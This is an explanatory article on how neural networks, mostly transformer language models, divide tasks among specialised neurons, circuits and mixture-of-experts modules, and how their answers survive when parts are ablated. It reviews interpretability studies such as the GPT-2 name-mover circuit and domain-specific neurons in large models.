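# Modular and general processing in neural networks, and how networks recover when a part fails

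## What do modular, general and recovery mean in a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple, connected numerical units. Training, rather than a designer, sets the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. Researchers who examine trained networks often find parts that matter mostly for one kind of task, but deleting such a part tends to do less harm than its apparent job would suggest. This could happen for several different reasons. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models.

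The best-known case is GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and it favours the right name in 99.3% of such sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a set of components that together cause a behaviour. Three of these heads, the "name movers", perform the last step, copying the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

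When they searched again, they found other heads now contributing to the answer, and named eight of them "backup name movers". They guessed that dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, had made the model robust to broken parts. Dropout can't be the full explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found one layer compensating for another in models trained without it.

### Inside a transformer

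A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head gives weights to the current and earlier positions and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. An MLP neuron works on one position at a time. It reads the stream, computes a number (its activation) and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the stream.

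After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a logit, a score that the model converts into the probability that the token comes next. If one token's logit is *d* higher than another's, that token is e^*d* times as probable. GPT-2 small's logit for the right name is on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong name, and a gap of that size means odds of about 35 to 1.

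Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to a logit gap also add up, apart from a rescaling step near the end. This is partly why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logits to probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on what the other components have contributed.

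Damage spreads in this design because later layers read the accumulated sum, so removing an early component changes the input to everything after it. A later component can become more active simply because its input is different, even if nothing in the network detects a fault.

### Removing a part, or swapping its activity

Ablation means removing a component's contribution by replacing its activity with something else, and the choice of replacement matters. Zero ablation uses zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value. If a head writes much the same constant on every input and later components depend on that constant, zeroing it breaks things unrelated to the task. Mean ablation uses the component's average activity over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activity on some other input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods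 delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep whatever is constant.

The reference set determines which information ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences containing three unrelated names. If they had averaged over their original test sentences, the ablated heads would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, which is a large clue to the answer.

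Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on a single scale. Suppose a neuron's activity is 10 on a true statement and 6 on a matching false one (invented numbers). The midpoint, 8, says nothing about which statement the model has read. For a replacement value *v*, the dose is

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ,

where *m* is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's activity minus the original's, here 6 − 10 = −4. Leaving the neuron alone gives λ = 1, the midpoint gives 0, and the partner's value gives −1, a full reversal. Setting the neuron to zero gives 2 × 8/(−4) = −4. What sounds like the cleanest removal is, for this neuron, a hard shove towards the wrong answer. On the matching false statement Δ is +4 and the same zero exaggerates the right answer instead.

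Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another to see what that activity causes. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component with the saved values. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The patch doesn't change what the two prompts share, such as being English sentences about a location. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would identify the components that track the language.

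Copying corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, whereas copying clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. If either of two components can supply the answer alone, corrupting just one changes nothing, so the first test misses both. The second test finds them because restoring either one brings the answer back. A search for backup components should probably include both tests.

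*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines a narrower form of patching that changes a component's activity only in the input to one particular later component. Wang and colleagues used a related technique to separate a head's direct effect, which is what it adds to the output by itself, from its total effect, which also includes the responses of later components.

### What counts as a module

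A module in a neural network can be architectural or functional. An architectural module is a part that the designers made separate. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each expert is one of many parallel subnetworks, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. A functional module is a set of components that matters much more for one kind of task than for others, whether or not anyone planned it.

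Structural modularity doesn't guarantee functional modularity, or the reverse. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that structural separation is generally not enough to make parts specialise unless the separation is extreme. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, similarly reports that training a system of modules end to end does not by itself make them specialise well. Functional modules can also emerge without being designed. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, report largely separate sets of neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning, and attribute this division to training rather than design.

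Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a functional module can be a subspace, a group of directions cutting across many neurons, rather than a set of neurons. For example, suppose one task needs a quantity *p* and another needs *q*, and a network has one neuron that holds *p* + *q* and a second that holds *p* − *q*. Deleting either neuron damages both tasks. But the sum of the two neurons is 2*p*, so removing that one direction erases *p* and leaves *q* intact. An experimenter who deleted only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network had no modules.

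One worry is that all this makes it too easy to call a network modular. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) points out that one can set two unrelated networks side by side and call the result a single network, and that a large model may have room for such an arrangement inside it. That seems right, so calling something "one network" tells us little about how many separate processes it contains. The functional definition is more informative because we can use it to predict which tasks will fail after damage and which won't.

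Psychology has a stricter notion. The idea of mental faculties divided by subject is old; the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Modularity*, posited one faculty for music and another for mathematics. The modern version comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book of 1983 lists nine marks of a mental module. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets them out, a module

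- handles a restricted subject matter (domain specificity);
- cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind (informational encapsulation);
- runs automatically and fast, gives relatively simple outputs and hides its intermediate steps from the rest of the mind;
- has its own neural location, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule.

To count as modular, a system needs most of these marks to an appreciable degree, and Fodor treated encapsulation as close to essential. His standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. The viewer knows the lines are equal, but the visual system can't use that knowledge. Fodor thought perception and language were modular in this sense but reasoning was not, because almost anything a person knows may bear on what to believe. Reasoning,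 on this view, closely resembles general processing, which is computation that serves many kinds of task and can be applied to new ones.

Only some of these marks carry over to neural networks. Researchers can test domain specificity by ablating a part and measuring which tasks suffer. They can also test for selective breakdown, and the strongest evidence is a double dissociation, where damage to each of two parts impairs a different task and spares the other task. Location is testable too, if directions count as locations. Speed and automatic operation do little to distinguish modules, because an ordinary transformer runs every component on every token in a fixed order. A network whose weights start out random has no innate modules, but researchers can still track when a part forms during training.

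Encapsulation can be tested, but doing so takes more work. Every later component can read from the residual stream, so the architecture doesn't isolate any of them. The test is to patch in information that a supposed module should ignore and check that its output doesn't change. Selective damage from ablation doesn't establish encapsulation. Encapsulation matters for recovery because a part that uses outside information may also get outside help when something upstream fails.

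### Five ways an answer can survive

In a hypothetical example, a small transformer is given "86 + 15 =" and must output either 101 or 102. (102 is the answer to 86 + 16, and Han and colleagues use this pair of sums as an example.) In the intact network, the logit for 101 is 4 higher than the logit for 102. An experimenter removes a component, A, so that A no longer contributes to the difference between the two logits, and the network still outputs 101. The five wirings below, with invented numbers, would all give this result.

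| Why the answer survives | A's push towards 101 | Push from the rest, before → after removal | Lead of 101, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A was not needed | 0 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| The same information was carried twice | 2 | 2 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| A backup took over | 4 | 0 → 3 | 4 → 3 |
| A counterweight was released | 5 | −1 → 1 | 4 → 1 |
| General processing found another way | 4 | 0 → 2 | 4 → 2 |

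**A may not be needed.** It might register whether the sum stands inside quotation marks, which has no bearing on the answer. This is fairly common. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites studies of transformers in which many heads and layers could be removed with little loss. But removing parts one at a time can make them look more dispensable than they are. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still picked the right name when they knocked out any single MLP after the first, but could no longer do the task when they knocked out all of those MLPs together.

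A and a second component, B, both work out the last digit, and each adds 2 to the network's preference for 101. After A is removed, B still adds 2, so the preference falls by half. B has not taken over A's work, because its own contribution is unchanged. Removing B as well would leave no preference for 101.

In **backup**, B reads the stream and adds almost nothing when A's result is present, but adds 3 when it is missing. Deleting B from the intact network would barely change the output, so a survey of intact networks can miss parts like B.

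**Counterweight.** Here B opposes A, subtracting 2 when A adds 5, and a third component, C, always adds 1. When A is removed, B has nothing to oppose, so its contribution rises from −2 to 0. Judged only by this change, B looks like a backup switching on. But B never adds to the score for 101, which remains the answer because of C. Wang and colleagues found two heads like B in GPT-2 small. They speculate that training produces such heads because they hedge the model's predictions, which limits the loss from confident mistakes.

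This possibility casts doubt on the opening case. Ahmad and colleagues re-examined the heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit and found that seven of the ten their method could reach respond in proportion to the missing signal, and that all seven are counterweights. They interpret the reported backup as opposition that was already active in the intact model. Their main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task scored at one token, so it is unclear how far the result extends. Real counterweights are also less clear-cut than B. In the four larger models they studied, some opposing directions passed through zero under strong enough interventions and began to support the right answer, which made them hard to distinguish from backups.

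**General processing.** Suppose A is a store of memorised sums. Without A, components that also handle prices, dates and clock times produce the answer by adding 10 to 86 and then 5 more. In the table, this looks like a backup with a slightly weaker push, and no measurement on this one sum could distinguish general processing from a backup. That would require testing whether the compensating components matter for other tasks and whether they can do sums that were not in the training data. One candidate for a general resource of this kind is a workspace, a limited set of representations that many different processes can write to and read from.

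These explanations can overlap, because "backup" describes when a part contributes and "general" describes what else it can do. General components might be inactive until A disappears, or they might run alongside it all the time. Showing that a part is a backup therefore doesn't show whether it is general, and vice versa.

### Recovery over time, and damage from outside

The quickest kind of recovery happens within one forward pass, a single run from the input to the scores for the next token. The weights stay fixed, and recovery comes only from how later components respond to the altered stream. Self-repair is the part of the ablated component's direct effect that those later components compensate for.

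A damaged model may also recover by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. If the toy network can no longer produce 101 directly, it might write "86 + 10 = 96" and then "96 + 5 = 101". Each token requires another pass through the same damaged network, but later passes can use the intermediate result, and each step may be easy enough for the parts that remain. The model can succeed this way even if no self-repair happens within any single pass.

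Further training is different because it changes the weights. After training on a few thousand sums, another component may have learned to do what A did. That shows the network could acquire a replacement, which is much weaker than showing that it already had one when A was removed.

A network can also fail because of its input, even when every component is intact. A smudged digit in "86 + 1? =" removes information that no spare component can supply, while "eighty-six plus fifteen" keeps the information but in a form the toy network may not have seen. A network that withstands internal damage may still fail on unusual input. GPT-2 small hardly suffered from losing its three name movers, but Wang and colleagues found that it rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time when a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" came between the two clauses of the original prompt. The rate on the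 ordinary sentences was 0.7%. The circuit works by detecting the repeated name, and the added sentence makes both names repeat. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors.

In practice, internal damage and unfamiliar input are hard to separate fully. A crude ablation can leave the residual stream in a state that no ordinary sentence would produce, so every later component receives unfamiliar input.

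## Do language models sort their abilities into separate parts?

Large language models seem to use different neurons for different kinds of task, at least among the neurons that matter most. The broadest evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who studied six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The models have 24 to 123 billion parameters (weights), and the smallest is nearly 200 times the size of GPT-2 small.

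Han and colleagues' 46 tasks fall into four domains. Eight language tasks cover skills such as verb agreement and forming the plurals of invented words. Twenty formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine physical tasks ask, for example, whether an object will float, melt or bounce, and nine social tasks ask what someone feels, wants or believes. The researchers chose these domains because neuroscientists associate each with its own network in the human brain. They concede that nobody has checked many of the individual tasks against brain activity.

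Every task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of closely matched prompts with different right answers. For example, the model should answer that Ali feels joyful if Ali won the competition and sad if Ali lost. As in activation patching, comparing the two prompts cancels out whatever they have in common.

### Scoring every neuron

The obvious way to find the neurons behind an answer would be activation patching, one neuron at a time. Each of these models has between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons, so that would take millions of runs for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all of those results from a few runs:

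1. Run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activation at the last token before the answer.
2. Take the logit of the original prompt's answer minus the logit of the other prompt's answer. Call this lead *L*.
3. Work backwards through the network to get each neuron's gradient, which is how much *L* would change per unit of change in that neuron's activation.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's two activations.

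In symbols, neuron *i* gets the score

score(*i*) = (*z*ₒ − *z*ₐ) × ∂*L*/∂*z*,

where *z*ₒ and *z*ₐ are its activations on the original and alternative prompts. Suppose the prompt is "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and the alternative is "The key on the table", which calls for "is". A neuron has an activation of 3 on the first and 1 on the second, and each extra unit of activation raises the lead of "are" by 0.2 (invented numbers). Its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so giving it the singular value should cut the lead by about 0.4. Another neuron might distinguish "keys" from "key" just as sharply but have no influence on the verb. Its gradient is zero, and so is its score.

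Han and colleagues added up the scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores. This left between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

This method can miss several kinds of neuron that matter for recovery. A neuron that does the same thing on both prompts scores zero, however important it is. If a general process sets up the problem in the same way whether Ali won or lost, minimal pairs won't reveal it, so the method favours specialised neurons. It also treats each neuron's effect as linear and, like ablating one part at a time, can overlook backups and pairs of neurons where either one would be enough. Because Han and colleagues kept only positive scores, their lists leave out counterweights.

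### Separate neurons, with some sharing

Han and colleagues compared pairs of tasks using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both tasks' lists of top neurons divided by the number on at least one list. The index averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the lists are equally long, two tasks from the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons, and two from different domains share roughly 6%.

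So the four domains are fairly distinct, but none of them is a single block of neurons that all its tasks use. Even within a domain, two tasks have mostly different top neurons. And 6% is small but well above accident, because two random lists of this length would share about 0.1%. (Random lists are a lenient comparison, since some neurons may influence almost everything.)

Neurons for all four domains are most common in the same middle and late layers, where they sit side by side. Only the language neurons are also common in early layers, which is consistent with the model parsing a sentence before reasoning about it.

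How separate the domains look depends on the cutoff. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap is 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, so the ratio shrinks from about 4 to 1.4. The better of Han and colleagues' two explanations seems to be that the most influential neurons are specialised, and a wider cutoff brings in weaker neurons that many tasks share. Their other explanation is that larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random lists of that size would have a Jaccard index of only about 2.6%, so chance can't account for much of the overlap.

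### What the damage leaves intact

Overlap alone doesn't show that these neurons cause anything. Han and colleagues therefore took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and set those neurons to the values they would have had on the other prompt of the pair. For example, the model processes a prompt in which Ali won, while one or two thousand of its neurons have the values they would have if Ali had lost.

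Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The same-domain average is high partly because formal reasoning, which had the largest drop, accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairings. Weighting the four domains equally lowers it to about 19 points.

| Domain | Accuracy before | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy left (approx.) | Drop on tasks in other domains |
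|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 84% | 20.4 | 64% | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 85% | 32.0 | 53% | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 81% | 16.0 | 65% | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 83% | 7.9 | 75% | 2.0 |

The language result is the clearest, with a drop 44 times as large inside the domain as outside it. The difference for social reasoning is in the same direction but isn't statistically significant, so the case for separate social neurons depends more on the overlap results than on the damage results.

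Random guessing on each prompt would score 25% in the "accuracy left" column, because a model gets credit for a pair only if it prefers the right answer on both prompts. A model that ignores the difference between the prompts would score zero, because it would give the same answer to both and get one wrong. By either standard, the damaged models kept a lot of their ability. Even in formal reasoning, they kept nearly half of their advantage over random guessing.

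Perhaps the main reason is that most of the neurons the tested task relies on were still working. Han and colleagues altered neurons from a different task in the same domain, and such tasks share only about a quarter of their top neurons. They did not test a task after altering its own top neurons, because some damage would be inevitable, but the size of that damage would be very useful for studying recovery. They also left the attention heads and every neuron below the cutoff unaltered. When they altered the top 5% of neurons in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the same-domain drop grew to 43 points, but the drop in other domains grew to nearly 17.

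Much of the harm also seems to come from feeding the model false information rather than from taking information away. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the chosen neurons' activity with its average lowered the formal reasoning score by 8.0 points, compared with 32.9 for the misleading values. In language, the drop was 6.2 points instead of 19.6, and in physical and social reasoning it was under 2 points. Setting the neurons to zero lowered scores by between 1.5 and 8.5 points. These smaller drops are the relevant measure of how well a model works without a part, and they suggest that it works rather well.

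This could be due to duplicated information, backups, released counterweights or general processing. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't measure how the remaining neurons responded.

The accuracy figures can't show whether a model could recover by writing out its steps, because Han and colleagues scored every task by the probability that the model gave to fixed answers straight after the prompt, before it could work anything out. In their one example of free writing, they asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car for days would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model got the physics right in broken grammar when its top 5% of language neurons were set to zero, and wrote grammatical sentences that reached the wrong conclusions when its top physical neurons were set to zero instead. Writing at length didn't correct the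 physics in the second case, but this is one question and a much larger lesion than in the main experiment.

### Is the grouping in the model or in the text?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so the domains might only reflect vocabulary. Han and colleagues tested this by having an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups by shared neurons and, separately, by similarity of wording. The groups based on neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what random grouping would give. The groups based on wording scored at most 0.39 across four measures of text similarity.

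Han and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on GPT-2 small. It scored 77% on the language tasks but only 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning, because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and the difference was barely detectable. They conclude that the division appears only in models that can do the tasks.

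This control shows that the prompts alone don't produce the result. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because attribution patching only works if the model responds to the difference between the two prompts. Where GPT-2 doesn't respond, the scores contain little signal, so we would expect little overlap however the model is organised. The control also can't rule out that format contributes to the result in the large models. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use one template with two solved examples, and neurons that handle that template's answers could raise the overlap between those tasks.

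Han and colleagues suggest that training produces this division because it reduces interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require logic, physics and a sense of people's motives at the same time. Separate neurons would keep these from getting mixed up and let the model learn about one domain without overwriting another. This explanation is plausible, but comparing finished models doesn't test it. Han and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found similar divisions. In 2019 Yang and colleagues found that simple recurrent networks trained on many tasks developed groups of neurons that were active in only one task. In 2022 Dobs and colleagues found that a vision network trained on faces and objects split into a subnetwork for each.

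### Comparing connections instead of neurons

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) give a rather different picture in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They distinguish getting the form of language right (formal competence) from using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story (functional competence). These names can be confusing because formal reasoning counts as functional competence, so this section uses "form tasks" and "use tasks" instead.

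*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared five form tasks with five use tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The form tasks included verb agreement and naming the category that roses belong to. The use tasks included the "Mary and John" problem and recalling a country's capital.

They looked for circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLPs. Their method is a refinement of attribution patching that takes the gradient at several points on the way from one prompt to the other and averages them, which reduces the straight-line error. For each task they kept the fewest connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured this as faithfulness,

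*F* = (*m*_circuit − *m*_corrupted) / (*m*_full − *m*_corrupted),

where *m* is a score such as the lead of "are" over "is". To get the circuit's score, they gave every connection outside the circuit its activity from the other prompt. *F* is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than a model reading the wrong prompt.

The circuits for form tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the circuits for use tasks. If the models had a language module, the form circuits should overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with the rest. The median Jaccard index, given here as a fraction, was 0.15 between two form tasks, 0.11 between two use tasks, and 0.11 between a form task and a use task. Overlap was high only for closely related tasks, such as the 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country.

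But the two kinds of task did separate when Hanna and colleagues ran each task with another task's circuit. A form circuit recovered a median of 0.11 of another form task's performance, and a use circuit recovered 0.14 of another use task's. Between the two kinds, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. Recovery was low even within each kind, but a clustering algorithm that used these scores put all five form tasks in their own group. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from single neurons. Overlap and performance can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while performance depends more on the connections with the largest effects.

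Much of the conflict with Han and colleagues may come from the studies' different cutoffs. Han and colleagues compared only the most influential thousandth of neurons and didn't test whether those neurons were enough to do the task. Hanna and colleagues included as much of the model as they needed to reach 85%. When Han and colleagues widened their cutoff to 5%, overlap within domains was 1.4 times overlap between them. Hanna and colleagues' medians, 0.15 and 0.11, give about the same ratio. The units and tasks differ, so the match may be partly luck. Still, both results fit a model whose most important parts are specialised and whose many weaker parts are widely shared.

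Whether abilities look separate also depends on the unit being studied. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included every MLP block, and that connections between MLPs made up most of what the circuits shared. They call this an "MLP backbone". Their finding is compatible with the separate neurons that Han and colleagues found, because one MLP block contains tens of thousands of neurons, and different tasks can use different ones. The two groups also use the word "neuron" differently. Han and colleagues mean a unit inside an MLP. Hanna and colleagues use it for one number in the vector that a component adds to the residual stream, and each of these numbers combines the contributions of many inner units.

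### When the same sum comes in words

If models have arithmetic circuits, "2 * 12 + 3" and "two times twelve plus three" should both use them. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested this in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same circuit method as Hanna and colleagues. They also gave the models the same input as in ordinary arithmetic but had them spell the expression out in words instead of calculating it, which requires a different ability.

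The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-8B, with each circuit limited to the top 2.5% of connections. Each row is a circuit, and each column shows how much of a task's performance that circuit recovers.

| Circuit found for | Calculating in numerals | Calculating in words | Spelling out | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculating in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
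| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The two calculation circuits are practically interchangeable, so notation doesn't determine the circuit. This is good evidence that domains are more than groups of similar-looking prompts. The calculation circuits are also useless for verb agreement. Kisako and colleagues therefore conclude that language and arithmetic are largely separate. The broad pattern held with circuits of other sizes.

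The separation is less clear in the other direction. The verb agreement circuit recovers 0.24 of calculation performance, which is 40% of what the calculation circuit recovers, and the spelling circuit recovers 0.48. Kisako and colleagues suspect that a fixed size of 2.5% gives spelling more connections than it needs, some of which help with arithmetic. When they kept only enough connections to preserve 85% of performance on each task, the spelling circuits transferred less well to other tasks. They also warn that a few influential connections may support several tasks, so circuits with little overlap aren't necessarily independent.

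The verb agreement circuit scores 1.13 on its own task, which means it performs better alone than the whole model does. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score is 1.60. Hanna and colleagues explain that a score above 1 suggests the circuit has left out connections that work against the right answer. We would expect such a score if the model contains parts that counteract others, but the score doesn't identify those parts.

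Kisako and colleagues also looked for overlap between grammar and arithmetic. A sentence has a nested structure, and so does 6 + 2 * 5, where the multiplication comes first. They asked the models to pick out the first part to calculate in an expression, and the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for expressions recovered only 0.14 of the sentence task, and the circuit for sentences recovered 0.18 of the expression task. This may be because the models do arithmetic using memorised patterns instead of parsing the expression first. The test is rough, though, because the main experiments scored only the first token of each answer, which for "2 * 5" is just the "2".

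### Choosing neurons by how active they are

Neuroscientists often find a brain region by comparing activity in two conditions, a method called a contrast localiser. To find the language network, for example, they look for areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied the same contrast to 18 language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They selected the units whose activity differed most between the two conditions, set them to zero, and found that the models got worse at language tasks. Attempts to find reasoning units this way gave mixed results.

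Hanna and colleagues think the language result may be an artefact. A few neurons in these models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so they are likely to show large differences between any two conditions. Models are also so sensitive to these neurons that rounding their values too coarsely can severely damage performance, and setting them to zero is a more drastic change. If the localiser mostly picks up such outliers, removing them would do harm whether or not they have anything to do with language. This is a strong objection to the method but a weaker one to the general idea of language neurons, because Han and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the answer, replaced their activations with realistic values, and found damage almost entirely confined to language.

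The localiser did poorly in a direct test on social and mathematical reasoning. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) examined 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Their social contrast compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, which is also a wrong representation but not one held in a mind. Their mathematical contrast compared hard sums with easy ones. They zeroed the 1% of units that each contrast ranked highest and, for comparison, the 1% that it ranked lowest and 15 random selections.

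Removing the top-ranked units did no significantly greater harm than removing the comparison units, and on a benchmark of mathematics problems, removing the lowest-ranked units did the most harm. A unit can respond strongly to hard sums without contributing to the answer, so activity alone doesn't show which units contribute. Attribution patching is meant to identify them by multiplying the difference in activity by an estimate of its effect. The contrasts may also be at fault, because hard and easy sums both need arithmetic, and subtracting the activity for one from the activity for the other could cancel out the neurons that the experimenters were looking for.

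Localisers may work better on narrower questions. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to grammar and reached the conclusion in their title, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*. This is easier to reconcile with the results of Hanna and colleagues than it looks, because the form tasks Hanna and colleagues used also included word meanings and plurals of invented words, which have less in common than different kinds of agreement do.

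### The multiple-demand network

In the human brain, arithmetic, logic and code all engage the multiple-demand network, a set of mainly frontal and parietal regions. Jamaa and colleagues describe this network as supporting working memory, attention and control, taking part in many kinds of task, and becoming more active as tasks get harder. It is probably the closest thing the brain has to general-purpose machinery. Han and colleagues call the models' formal reasoning neurons the counterpart of this network. If they are right, removing those neurons should hurt performance on difficult problems of every kind, not just arithmetic.

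Altering the formal reasoning neurons lowered scores in the other domains by only 3.0 points, compared with 4.1 points for the physical reasoning neurons. On this evidence, the formal reasoning neurons look more like a specialized system for formal problems than a general reasoning system. This evidence is limited because the physical and social questions were mostly short and may not have been very demanding, and because minimal pairs would hide any control process that runs the same way on both prompts.

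Jamaa and colleagues found something that looks like the predicted pattern. On all three of their social benchmarks, removing the units from the mathematical contrast hurt performance more than removing the units from the social contrast. But removing the mathematical-contrast units hurt mathematics no more than removing random units did, so they are poor candidates for a general reasoning system.

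## Does building a network from modules keep failures local?

Researchers have to look for functional modules in an ordinary language model, but a mixture-of-experts model has modules, called experts, built in. They can therefore remove one expert and see how far the damage spreads. The damage is often small, but usually not because each expert handles only one subject. Many experts handle several, and some seem to matter for nearly everything.

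### How a router chooses experts

In most layers of these models, several expert MLPs take the place of the single MLP. The router scores every expert for the current token by comparing the residual stream with a learned vector for that expert, and only the *k* highest-scoring experts run. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, write the layer's output as

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the *k* chosen experts,

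where *x* is the layer's input, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is its routing weight. The weights come from the scores *s* by the formula *g*ᵢ = e^*s*ᵢ / Σⱼ e^*s*ⱼ, so they add up to 1 across all the experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. If the router's scores are 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0 (invented numbers), the routing weights are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so experts 1 and 2 run. The table shows how much each expert adds to the right answer's lead over a wrong one.

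| Expert | Routing weight | Effect at a weight of 1 | Intact | Expert 1 zeroed | Expert 1 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Whether the router sends the token elsewhere depends on how the experimenter removes the expert. Zeroing deletes expert 1's output after the router has chosen, so nothing in that layer replaces it. Masking removes expert 1 from the options before the router chooses, so the router picks experts 2 and 3, with new weights of 0.6 and 0.3.

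Masking recovers 1.2 of the 2.0 that expert 1 supplied. Half of this comes from expert 3, which was idle before. The other half comes from expert 2, whose computation is unchanged but whose weight rises because the weights must add up to 1. Someone who saw expert 2's contribution double could easily mistake expert 2 for a backup. Even if expert 1 is zeroed instead of masked, the routers in later layers receive a changed stream and may choose different experts.

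### What happens when an expert is missing

Engmann and colleagues zeroed experts in three models as the models processed Wikipedia text, one token position at a time. One model, OLMoE, has 16 layers of 64 experts and uses eight per layer for each token. In OLMoE, they also removed up to seven of the eight active experts in a layer, starting with the one with the largest routing weight.

In the five layers they tested between the first and the tenth, removing seven experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083. Loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual next token, so a rise of 0.083 lowers that probability by about 8%. In the last layer, removing a single expert did as much damage as removing seven in the earlier layers, and removing seven raised the loss by 0.431, which lowers the probability by about 35%. The damage from removing seven was uneven across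 positions. The median rise was below 0.02, but in the worst 5% of positions the correct token became at least 14 times less likely.

Engmann and colleagues attribute the earlier layers' tolerance to redundancy, but their experiment doesn't show that the experts in a layer duplicate one another. There are at least two other explanations. The early experts may contribute little, since removing one moved the residual stream 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first. Or later layers may compensate for the loss, which is possible for the tenth layer but not for the last. If compensation is the reason, tolerance should fade gradually between the eleventh layer and the fifteenth, but Engmann and colleagues didn't test those layers.

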